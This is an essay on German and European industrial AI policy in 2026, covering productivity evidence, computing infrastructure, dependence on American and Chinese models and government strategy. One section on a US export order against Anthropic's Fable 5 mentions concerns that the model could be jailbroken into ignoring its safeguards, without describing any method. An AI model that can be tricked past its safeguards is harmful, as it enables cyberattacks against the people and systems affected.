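Germany's High-Tech Agenda promises 18 billion euros before 2029, but AI shares this money with five other fields, including quantum computing and nuclear fusion. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation calculated that AI-related spending makes up only 0.15 per cent of the core federal budget. Its director, Stefan Heumann, told taz that there is currently a lot of AI in the shop window and little in the engine room. Total spending on AI is higher, because a special fund outside the core budget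 pays for most of the digital ministry's work. Heumann warns that projects that depend on this fund could lose their money when it runs out.

### What AI does for productivity

Reiche's ministry projects that widespread use of AI in industry could add at least one percentage point a year to German economic growth, starting in 2026, according to DW. Manufacturing makes up roughly a fifth of the German economy, so to add that much by itself, it would have to grow about five percentage points faster every year than it otherwise would. That seems very unlikely while companies are buying fewer robots and most small manufacturers have no AI in production.

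The German Economic Institute (IW) in Cologne is much more cautious. According to the trade magazine Computer&Automation, it expects German productivity to grow by 0.9 per cent a year between 2025 and 2030 and by 1.2 per cent a year in the 2030s. The ministry expects more economic growth from industrial AI alone than IW expects in productivity growth from all sources, including AI. The comparison isn't exact, because an economy can also grow when people work more hours, but AI would have to contribute mainly by raising productivity.

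Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity growth. Estimates in the studies Zimmermann cites range from 0.05 to 2.8 percentage points a year, for various countries over the next ten to fifteen years. KfW Research found no clear acceleration yet in the United States, where productivity grew by about 2.3 per cent in 2024 and 2.2 per cent in 2025.

#### Losses before gains in American factories

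The most detailed evidence on manufacturing also comes from the United States. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the Census Bureau's 2021 survey with a second dataset on about 55,000 manufacturing firms. They scored each plant on how many kinds of AI it used and compared the score with the plant's productivity, meaning how much it produced from its labour, machines and materials.

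Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in the score, a common measure of how much plants differ, was associated with 1.33 per cent lower productivity. Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so this comparison can overstate or understate the effect. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked at plants whose decision depended on whether they had enough AI skills. They estimated that these plants lost about 44 per cent of their productivity. They do not consider this loss typical, and a company that is already highly digital could avoid it.

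Such losses can arise, for example, when a system learns the best settings for a press, because it has to try new settings and some produce worse parts than the old ones. The company may also keep more half-finished parts in stock in case the new system fails, and buy robots to keep up with a faster step elsewhere on the line. McElheran and colleagues found that plants using AI held more stock, spent more on robots and cut jobs.

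The gains came later. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Firms that used more AI also added jobs over that period, while employment in American manufacturing as a whole fell. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. The later figures include only businesses that survived, so they may overstate the average outcome.

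Older plants suffered most of the early losses. About half of their losses came from giving up management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets and problems. For example, if workers stop writing faults on a whiteboard for the engineers because the software is supposed to find faults, the plant loses knowledge that the software doesn't have.

This matters for the Mittelstand, where many companies are decades old and depend on experienced staff. A German manufacturer could reduce the risk by keeping its old routines until it knows the AI works. Large groups also have an advantage over a family company with a single plant. McElheran and colleagues estimated that plants without AI were about 40 per cent more productive per worker if they belonged to a company that used it elsewhere, perhaps because companies pass on what they learn from one plant to another.

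The study covered AI that predates today's language models. These models are easier to use and can help engineers build and correct other systems, so the early losses may now be smaller. But firms still need to reorganise their production lines. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI isn't "plug-and-play", particularly for established firms.

#### Evidence from German companies

Results for Germany are more encouraging but less specific to factories. Dirk Czarnitzki and two co-authors found in 2023 that AI raised productivity in a sample of German firms from both services and manufacturing. McElheran and colleagues count this work among several surveys with contradictory results on short-term effects. Both findings can be right, since a firm with good data and the necessary staff may gain from the same system that disrupts a less prepared competitor.

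Many German companies also say that AI has made them more productive, according to iwd's *Künstliche Intelligenz macht Unternehmen leistungsfähiger* (2025). This is their own assessment, and managers can easily notice that a report took an hour instead of a day but may miss the time staff spent on a failed pilot project.

### Computing power for industry

Deutsche Telekom opened its Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026. The company converted an existing data centre in six months, a job that normally takes one to two years, and installed nearly 10,000 Nvidia chips. The main intended customers are carmakers, machine builders and robotics companies. Early users included Agile Robots, a Munich company that combines AI with robotics, and PhysicsX, which makes software for technical simulations.

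Telekom says this is enough computing power for all 450 million people in the EU to use an AI assistant at the same time, according to DW. That would be about 45,000 people per chip. Soofi S reached 4,800 tokens a second on one chip with long texts. At that speed, 45,000 people waiting for an answer would each receive about one token every nine seconds. The chip would produce more tokens per second with shorter texts and more requests at once, but the claim is plausible only if very few people are waiting for an answer at any given moment.

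The capacity is more impressive for industrial AI. Companies need a data centre mainly for large simulations, robot models and language models, not for small defect detectors. A few weeks after the opening, Telekom said customers were using more than a third of the capacity. In November it announced plans to double the computing power, inSüdthüringen reported. Even then, the site would have only about 0.2 per cent of the capacity Stanford's researchers counted worldwide.

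The October declaration of intent with Nvidia is meant to involve small and medium-sized companies and research institutes as well as large corporations, according to taz. The government says the cooperation will strengthen Germany's technological sovereignty. It could if German companies learn to build the planned open models themselves. But Nvidia already supplies the chips in Munich, so the agreement also increases Germany's dependence on one American company.

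### What holds companies back

More computing power would do little for the companies that told Destatis why they don't use AI. Of those that had considered using it, 65 per cent said they lacked the knowledge, 61 per cent had concerns about data protection and 60 per cent were unsure about the legal consequences. Only 36 per cent said AI was too expensive, up from 28 per cent in 2024. American plants most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as their reasons.

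In Zimmermann's analysis, companies that get ideas for digital projects from trade journals, fairs or advisers are particularly likely to use AI, while the link is weaker for those that get ideas from research institutes and specialised service providers. He concludes that many companies struggle to find a first practical use, and that simple information can help them more than a complicated research partnership. Visiting a similar company that already inspects its parts with AI might therefore help a small manufacturer more than access to 10,000 chips.

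Managers can also be too cautious. AI projects in Germany often get stuck as pilots. Ishansh Gupta of BMW told DW that German firms often try to perfect their AI products before releasing them, while American and Chinese companies release imperfect versions and learn from their users. Releasing early suits a program that searches maintenance manuals better than a system that inspects brakes or steers a heavy robot, where the first users would suffer the consequences of mistakes.

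Peter Leibinger, president of the industry federation BDI, sees great opportunities in combining industry with AI but called the economic situation serious, according to CNA. His demand for a better investment climate fits the robot figures. A manufacturer that has postponed buying a new production line won't install AI on it either.

Jürgen Kerner of the metalworkers' union IG Metall wants companies to compete by being "better instead of cheaper". The American results give him some support, since young firms that wanted to grow coped best with the early losses. A company that uses AI mainly to cut jobs may also lose the people who know how its machines behave. Employee representatives don't seem to keep AI out of German companies. Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) found that establishments in Baden-Württemberg with a works council, the elected body that represents employees, use AI more often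 than those without one. Works councils are more common in large companies, which probably explains part of the difference.

Antonio Krüger of DFKI supports the focus on industrial AI but doubts that it can stop the long-term decline of manufacturing. He told DW that industry will still play a big role in five to ten years but will no longer be the most important sector, and that Germany should move towards digital services. AI can help cut a factory's costs and defects, but it can't make Chinese customers want German cars, and German exports to China fell to 81.8 billion euros in 2025, the lowest in a decade.

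## Whether industrial AI can succeed on other countries' language models

Most German companies that use AI buy it from others, and the strongest language models on sale are American or Chinese. Finished programs that inspect parts or predict failures run without an LLM, so manufacturers can use them whatever happens abroad. But their engineers build and repair such programs much faster with a strong LLM, and foreign companies and governments decide whether they can use one. In autumn 2026, European politicians and AI companies argued publicly about whether Europe can accept this dependence.

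### Who wants European frontier models

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a position close to Reiche's. In her State of the Union address on 16 September (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2026), she said Europe doesn't need to develop frontier technology itself to "draw the greatest value from it". In October, Politico quoted Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish company Legora, as saying that trying to build a competitive frontier lab now feels like "very wishful thinking". He would rather Europe worked out how to make money from the technology.

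Björn Ommer, the Munich researcher who sat on the competition and AI commission, doesn't believe Germany will become sovereign by chasing the largest language models and training them further on its own data. According to taz, he wants Germany to build the infrastructure for physical and industrial AI, where fewer developers are active. He adds that frontier language models take far more resources to train and use than models for other kinds of data. Rafael Laguna de la Vera of the innovation agency SPRIND also wants to skip the current race, but only because he hopes Europe will invent what comes next. Unlike von der Leyen's argument, his works only if Europe eventually owns the leading technology.

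Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, is the leading opponent of relying on other countries' models. He made his case in a LinkedIn post titled "Build or surrender" and in a column for Le Monde, which ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises. People who would leave frontier models to others often argue that internet companies made their money from applications. Mensch replies that the internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns. The owner of a closed AI model can raise the price, retire a version or cut off access, and the model determines what an application built on it can do.

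At the German government's digital summit on 2 November, Mensch told Politico that Europe would be walking into a trap if it concentrated on industrial AI and left reasoning models to the United States and China, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. Reasoning models are LLMs that work through a problem in steps before they answer, and Mensch expects them to run factories and help design better products. Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL also wants Europe to have its own models and the whole chain of businesses around them. Jörg Bienert, whose association coordinates the Soofi project, warns of economic and political dependence.

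Most of these speakers would benefit if governments followed their advice.

| Speaker | What Europe should do | What the speaker stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen | Get the most value from frontier AI, whoever develops it | No commercial stake |
| Junestrand | Use the technology instead of catching up | Legora sells AI tools to law firms and profits from good, cheap models |
| Ommer | Concentrate on physical and industrial AI | More research money could go to image and video models, his own field |
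| Laguna | Invent the successors to today's models | His agency funds this work |
| Mensch | Build its own frontier models | Mistral sells large models |
| Kutylowski | Own models and the whole value chain | DeepL trains its own models |
| Bienert | Develop open European models | Soofi depends on public funding |

Deutschlandfunk reported that Mensch has asked governments to prefer European companies when they buy AI. Kutylowski signed an open letter in November with a similar request. The letter's 59 signatories want a dedicated AI budget for 2028 to 2034 and want existing EU spending on IT to favour European AI providers, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

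The disagreement is smaller than the slogans make it seem. Manufacturing is Mistral's largest market, so Mensch is not against industrial AI. The European Commission is supporting the EUROPA consortium's large model, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that it hadn't given up on frontier AI and that total dependence on other countries is risky. Von der Leyen sounded more worried at a conference in Paris in early December. She said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe must invest where dependence is most dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

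### How the US government cut off Fable 5

The best-known restriction came in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the closely related Mythos 5 to selected users. Mythos is unusually good at finding security holes in software. Fable had safeguards to keep people from using the same abilities for attacks, and it passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8.

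On Friday, 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the company now needed permission before it let any foreign national use either model. The rule depended on nationality, so it covered a German engineer working in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not an American working in Munich. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its security concern.

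To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). American companies therefore lost access too, although Bienert and others later described the event as a block on companies outside the United States. Anthropic's older models stayed available (Padmanabhan, *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access*, 2026). The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

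Anthropic believed the government was worried that someone could "jailbreak" Fable, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, a Lowyat article, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon and other companies had raised this concern. Anthropic said its own review had found only a few fairly minor vulnerabilities. The company was also suing the Pentagon at the time, after the defence secretary had moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. German customers had no part in any of this, and they could neither foresee the order nor do much about it.

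The government eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Lawyers had questioned whether export controls can regulate access to an AI model, but the agreement left that question unresolved.

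For a German manufacturer, the immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, so few companies can have built much on it, and those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. The precedent is more worrying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and tells AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If they introduce such checks, the next order could shut out only foreigners, and American customers would have no reason to complain.

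Mensch expects more such orders. According to dpa-AFX's *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026), he argued in Berlin that governments increasingly classify AI as a weapon of war and will therefore put the next generation of models under export controls. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China for similar reasons.

### Would the United States cut Europe off completely?

Six days after the order, however, the think tank Dezernat Zukunft published a paper concluding that American AI developers urgently need Europe. *Europe's AI Strategy* (Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx 2026) calculates how much the developers would have to earn to give their investors the expected return. If they can sell to 220 million office workers in the United States and allied industrial countries, each worker, or their employer, would have to pay about 800 dollars a month, compared with the 46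 dollars per person that the developers earn today. With only the 70 million American office workers as customers, the figure rises to 2,400 dollars, or 3,000 if AI eliminates a fifth of their jobs. Sigl-Glöckner and her colleagues consider that implausible.

The calculation makes a lasting ban on all American models look unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out. The developers need Europe's money, but the US government made the decision in June, and it can put security before their profits. Investors might also earn less than they hoped. A temporary ban on the newest model would cost the developers far less, so the calculation is little evidence against one. Sigl-Glöckner and her colleagues accept that the United States can hold back its best models until an open one catches up, but they think this matters mainly for cybersecurity and research and that most businesses would hardly notice.

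### Several suppliers, open models and own hardware

A company can prepare for a cut-off by using several suppliers. To switch quickly, it has to keep its instructions and data separate from any one model and have its own test cases to check whether the replacement works equally well. But a second supplier helps much less if the same government can stop both. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of being cut off in a given year. If the causes are independent, the company has a 1 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.1) of losing both that year. If one government would block both for the same reason, the chance is close to 10 per cent.

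June 2026 was more like the second case. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the US administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the government had requested this. A German company with contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI would have been limited to their older models.

A second supplier should therefore come from another country, and Mistral is the obvious European candidate. But relying on Mistral alone would replace one dependence with another. Standart's *Европа е в AI капан. Франция предупреди за опасна зависимост* reports that the French economy minister, Roland Lescure, said Europe is lost if European AI amounts to nothing but Mistral.

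Open-weight models offer better protection, because no government can recall a file that a company has already downloaded. According to Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues, the best ones trail the leading closed models by four months on average, somewhat less than the Institute for Progress estimated. For some industrial work, the difference in performance is small. In Chen, Zeng and Barros's test of fault-detection programs, switching from GPT-6 Astra to the open-weight Kimi K3 lowered the score by less than a tenth.

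Most of these models are Chinese, however, and Mensch points out that China could also restrict exports (Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetés érkezett, Európa súlyos csapdába sétál* (2026)). Companies could keep the models they had already downloaded, but a model that trails the frontier by four months today would trail it by 28 months after two years without a successor. Sigl-Glöckner and her colleagues think China is unlikely to stop publishing, because stopping would hand the market to the United States. Ermisch notes that DeepSeek doesn't disclose its training data, so users can't know what its developers may have censored. Censorship hardly matters when a model is used on bearings, but a company may reasonably hesitate to let a model it can't examine write the code for its machines.

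An open-weight model also needs hardware to run on. The parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company needs at least nine chips. At 30,000 dollars each, they cost about 270,000 dollars, not including the rest of the servers. A large manufacturer can easily afford that. A family company with 50 employees would do better to rent capacity in a German data centre such as Telekom's in Munich. The chips are American in either case, but an export ban would stop new deliveries without shutting down the chips already installed.

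Europe could also threaten to retaliate by withholding chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and it relies on optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Sigl-Glöckner and her colleagues want Europe to strengthen this position instead of building models. They concede that ASML itself depends on American parts, and that the United States used its influence in 2019 to stop the company from selling its most advanced machines to China. The threat would also work slowly, since the chips in American data centres would keep running for years. It might deter a lasting ban, but it would not have helped during the 19 days in June.

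A European frontier model would protect Europe best but is also the most expensive remedy. ITPro reports that research commissioned by CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mainly American companies, put the cost of sovereign AI for the EU at 115 billion euros over ten years. That is about six times the EU's own upper estimate of 18 billion. CCIA's members have an interest in a high figure, though other estimates are even higher.

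For ordinary factory work, a company can limit the risk at a reasonable price by keeping a good open-weight model ready. It has no similar protection for work that needs the best model. Mensch fears that Europe will get only second-tier export versions, and that would hurt a company competing with American rivals in chip design or software much sooner than a maker of brake parts.

### Who keeps the profit

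Even with secure access, Europe could pay most of what it gains from AI to the companies that own the models. Mensch has warned that if Europe only builds applications, it will be left with "leftovers" and a large trade deficit. According to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*, he said in Luxembourg that hosting and storage are becoming low-margin businesses and that the value now lies in the models.

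How much a model's owner can charge depends on the customer's next-best option. Suppose the best LLM saves the example plant one million euros a year, and that any LLM costs 100,000 euros a year to run. The plant will pay for the best model only if it is at least as well off as with the alternative:

highest price = savings with the best model − (savings with the alternative − price of the alternative)

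If the plant can save 900,000 euros with an open-weight model that costs 100,000 euros to run, it keeps 800,000 euros. The owner of the best model can therefore charge at most 200,000 euros.

| Alternative to the best model | Highest price | Plant keeps | Model owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1,000,000 | €0 | €900,000 |
| Open-weight model that saves €500,000 | €600,000 | €400,000 | €500,000 |
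| Open-weight model that saves €900,000 | €200,000 | €800,000 | €100,000 |
| Equally good rival, also sold at cost | €100,000 | €900,000 | €0 |

A plant that uses AI can keep most of the gain if it has a good alternative model to switch to, whether or not that model is German. A European model can therefore be worth more to Europe than it earns, because customers can use it to bargain with American suppliers. At the moment, Chinese open-weight models provide much of this bargaining power at no cost to Europe. In June 2026, a million tokens cost 24 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.60 dollars with Claude Opus 4.8, according to Sigl-Glöckner and her colleagues, who expect models to become interchangeable goods.

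European developers face the same competition. Portfolio reports that the German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones and got better results at half the cost. When Politico asked Mensch whether companies should accept higher prices or lower quality for the sake of sovereignty, he denied that they have to choose. He said Mistral doesn't need to win every benchmark, and that its new Mistral Large 4 beats the open Chinese models in cybersecurity and in analysing satellite and map images. Ecosia evidently did see a choice, and a manufacturer under cost pressure would probably also take the cheaper and better product unless its customers or the law required a European model.

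Cursor, an American maker of programming software, is the best example of a company that profited from somebody else's model. It adapted its own model from the Chinese Kimi K2.5, and SpaceX bought the company for 60 billion dollars. Sigl-Glöckner and her colleagues conclude that the money is in the software around a model. They also mention that only 1.6 per cent of Claude's code deals with the model itself, but the amount of code is a poor measure of value. Investors still expect more from the companies that own leading models. They valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars in its latest funding round before July, about sixteen times what SpaceX paid for Cursor. Anthropic also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code, so a company that builds applications on a supplier's model may have to compete with that supplier.

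Kutylowski gives software development as an example of money leaving Europe. Companies already spend some of the money that used to pay engineers on AI models. If a machine builder replaces a million euros of programming work with 300,000 euros of AI subscriptions, it saves 700,000 euros, but the 300,000 goes to the United States, and Germany also loses the taxes and social contributions on the salaries. If the company bought from Mistral, more of the money would stay in Europe, though mostly in France, and Mistral would still have to pay Nvidia for chips.

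The table also leaves out the plant's competitors. If every maker of brake parts saves 800,000 euros by using the same model, they will undercut one another, and much of the saving will go to the carmakers. The plant can keep more of it only if better data or better knowledge of its process lets it get better results from the model than its rivals do. Reiche's argument about industrial data therefore matters as much for profit as for technology. A German company can earn well using a foreign model if it has data that nobody else can collect, but cheap models give it no advantage over a Chinese plant that has similar data.

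### Whether general models will take over industrial tasks

Mensch's argument about capability also implies that if reasoning models come to run factories, the specialised models in which Germany wants to lead may lose their value. DeepL already faces this kind of competition in translation.

Specialised models will not keep their price advantage over general models for long. If the example plant sent a picture of each of its 100,000 daily parts to a general model, at about 1,000 tokens per picture, it would use 100 million tokens a day. At the June prices, that would cost 160 dollars with Claude Opus 4.8 and 24 dollars with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Speed and reliability are greater obstacles to using general models. An answer that takes two seconds over the internet comes too late on a line that allows half a second per picture, and the line would stop whenever the connection failed. General models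 also did much worse than a human expert at reading machine data in *FactoryBench*.

For now, general models are changing who can build specialised ones. A factory in Vietnam that has never employed a data scientist can have an agent build a usable detector from the factory's own measurements. The factory still needs the machine and the data. But part of Germany's advantage is its engineers' experience in building such systems, and that part shrinks as agents improve.

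Mensch's view that the general foundation matters most may also hold in robotics, since Black Forest Labs trained its robot model mostly on general video. In this case, however, the foundation is a world model built by a German company. Mensch wants Europe to be able to produce both reasoning models and world models, according to dpa-AFX. He therefore largely agrees about world models with Tanja Rückert of Bosch and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, who put industrial and physical AI first.

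A German lead in specialised models probably wouldn't last by itself, because general models are making such models easier to copy. Siemens has a stronger position, since its controllers already run many factories and a better language model doesn't replace them. Industrial companies seem unwilling to choose between using foreign models and building European ones. Siemens, which already works with several models and with Nvidia, agreed with BMW and Mistral in December to develop AI models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

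### What the German government wants

Chancellor Merz and two of his ministers gave accounts of Germany's position in 2026 that are hard to reconcile. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU spoke first, on 16 June, four days after the order against Anthropic. Germany had lacked access to Mythos even before the order. Dobrindt said that being able to shape new technology was an advantage in an AI race, and that otherwise "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims", according to dpa's *Minister* (2026). He thought China might soon have similar capabilities, and he preferred that Europe develop its own rather than rely on partners and friends.

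The next day, at the G7 summit in Évian, Merz relied on such partners. He said he hoped for close coordination with the US government because all countries should be able to use the new technology (Reuters' *Merz dringt auf Zugang der Europäer zu amerikanischen KI-Modellen* (2026)). The leaders discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. This access would help German companies quickly, but the United States would still decide who gets it. Merz also said Europe was determined to catch up.

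Reiche made her forecast to dpa in August. On 2 November Merz told the digital summit that Germany must and wants to become a front-runner ("Spitzenreiter") in digital technology, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf*. He also called for European frontier models and, Deutschlandfunk reported, announced more research into AI models to reduce dependence. In the same speech he praised Germany's broad industrial base, from international groups to small firms, as something most countries lack, and said AI offered it a chance that comes perhaps once in a century (Presse Augsburg's *Digitalgipfel*). He therefore shares Reiche's hopes for industry but doesn't want to give up on language models.

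A government task force led by Karsten Wildberger's digital ministry presented its report on the same day. The task force wants Germany to secure access to the world's leading models, strengthen European alternatives with France and Canada, and excel in industrial AI with highly specialised models, according to the dts news agency report *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). Germany is also supposed to have helped set up at least three European frontier labs by 2030, DCNews reports. The research ministry's AI Roadmap includes developing a frontier model among its milestones (Hightech Agenda Deutschland). Wildberger said sovereignty means above all having a choice, and that he still wants to live in a world of partnerships, AWP's *Deutscher Digitalminister will mehr Tempo bei KI* reported.

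*Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, an article on netzpolitik.org, describes this as a double strategy, with American models used until European ones can compete. Mensch welcomed the plan for three labs but said no single country can solve the problem, because Europe as a whole lacks capital and computing power.

Reiche, Merz and Dobrindt were addressing different questions, so their statements conflict less than they seem to. Reiche was predicting who will have the best language models. Merz was discussing what Europe should try to build, and a government can sensibly fund a model that it expects to rank third. Dobrindt was talking about security. All three could be right if Europe builds useful models that remain less capable than American ones.

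Funding three frontier labs would conflict with the competition and AI commission's advice to Reiche to direct money away from ever larger models, because the labs would need a great deal of it. Reiche's position conflicts most with Dobrindt's, because he needs a better model than industry does. A factory can inspect parts well with a model that is six months old. An authority defending a power grid may face attackers who use the newest model, and six months is plenty of time for them to find holes that an older model misses. If the government accepts Dobrindt's standard, a cheap open-weight model won't be enough, and Germany will have to pay to compete in the language-model race that Reiche expects it to lose.
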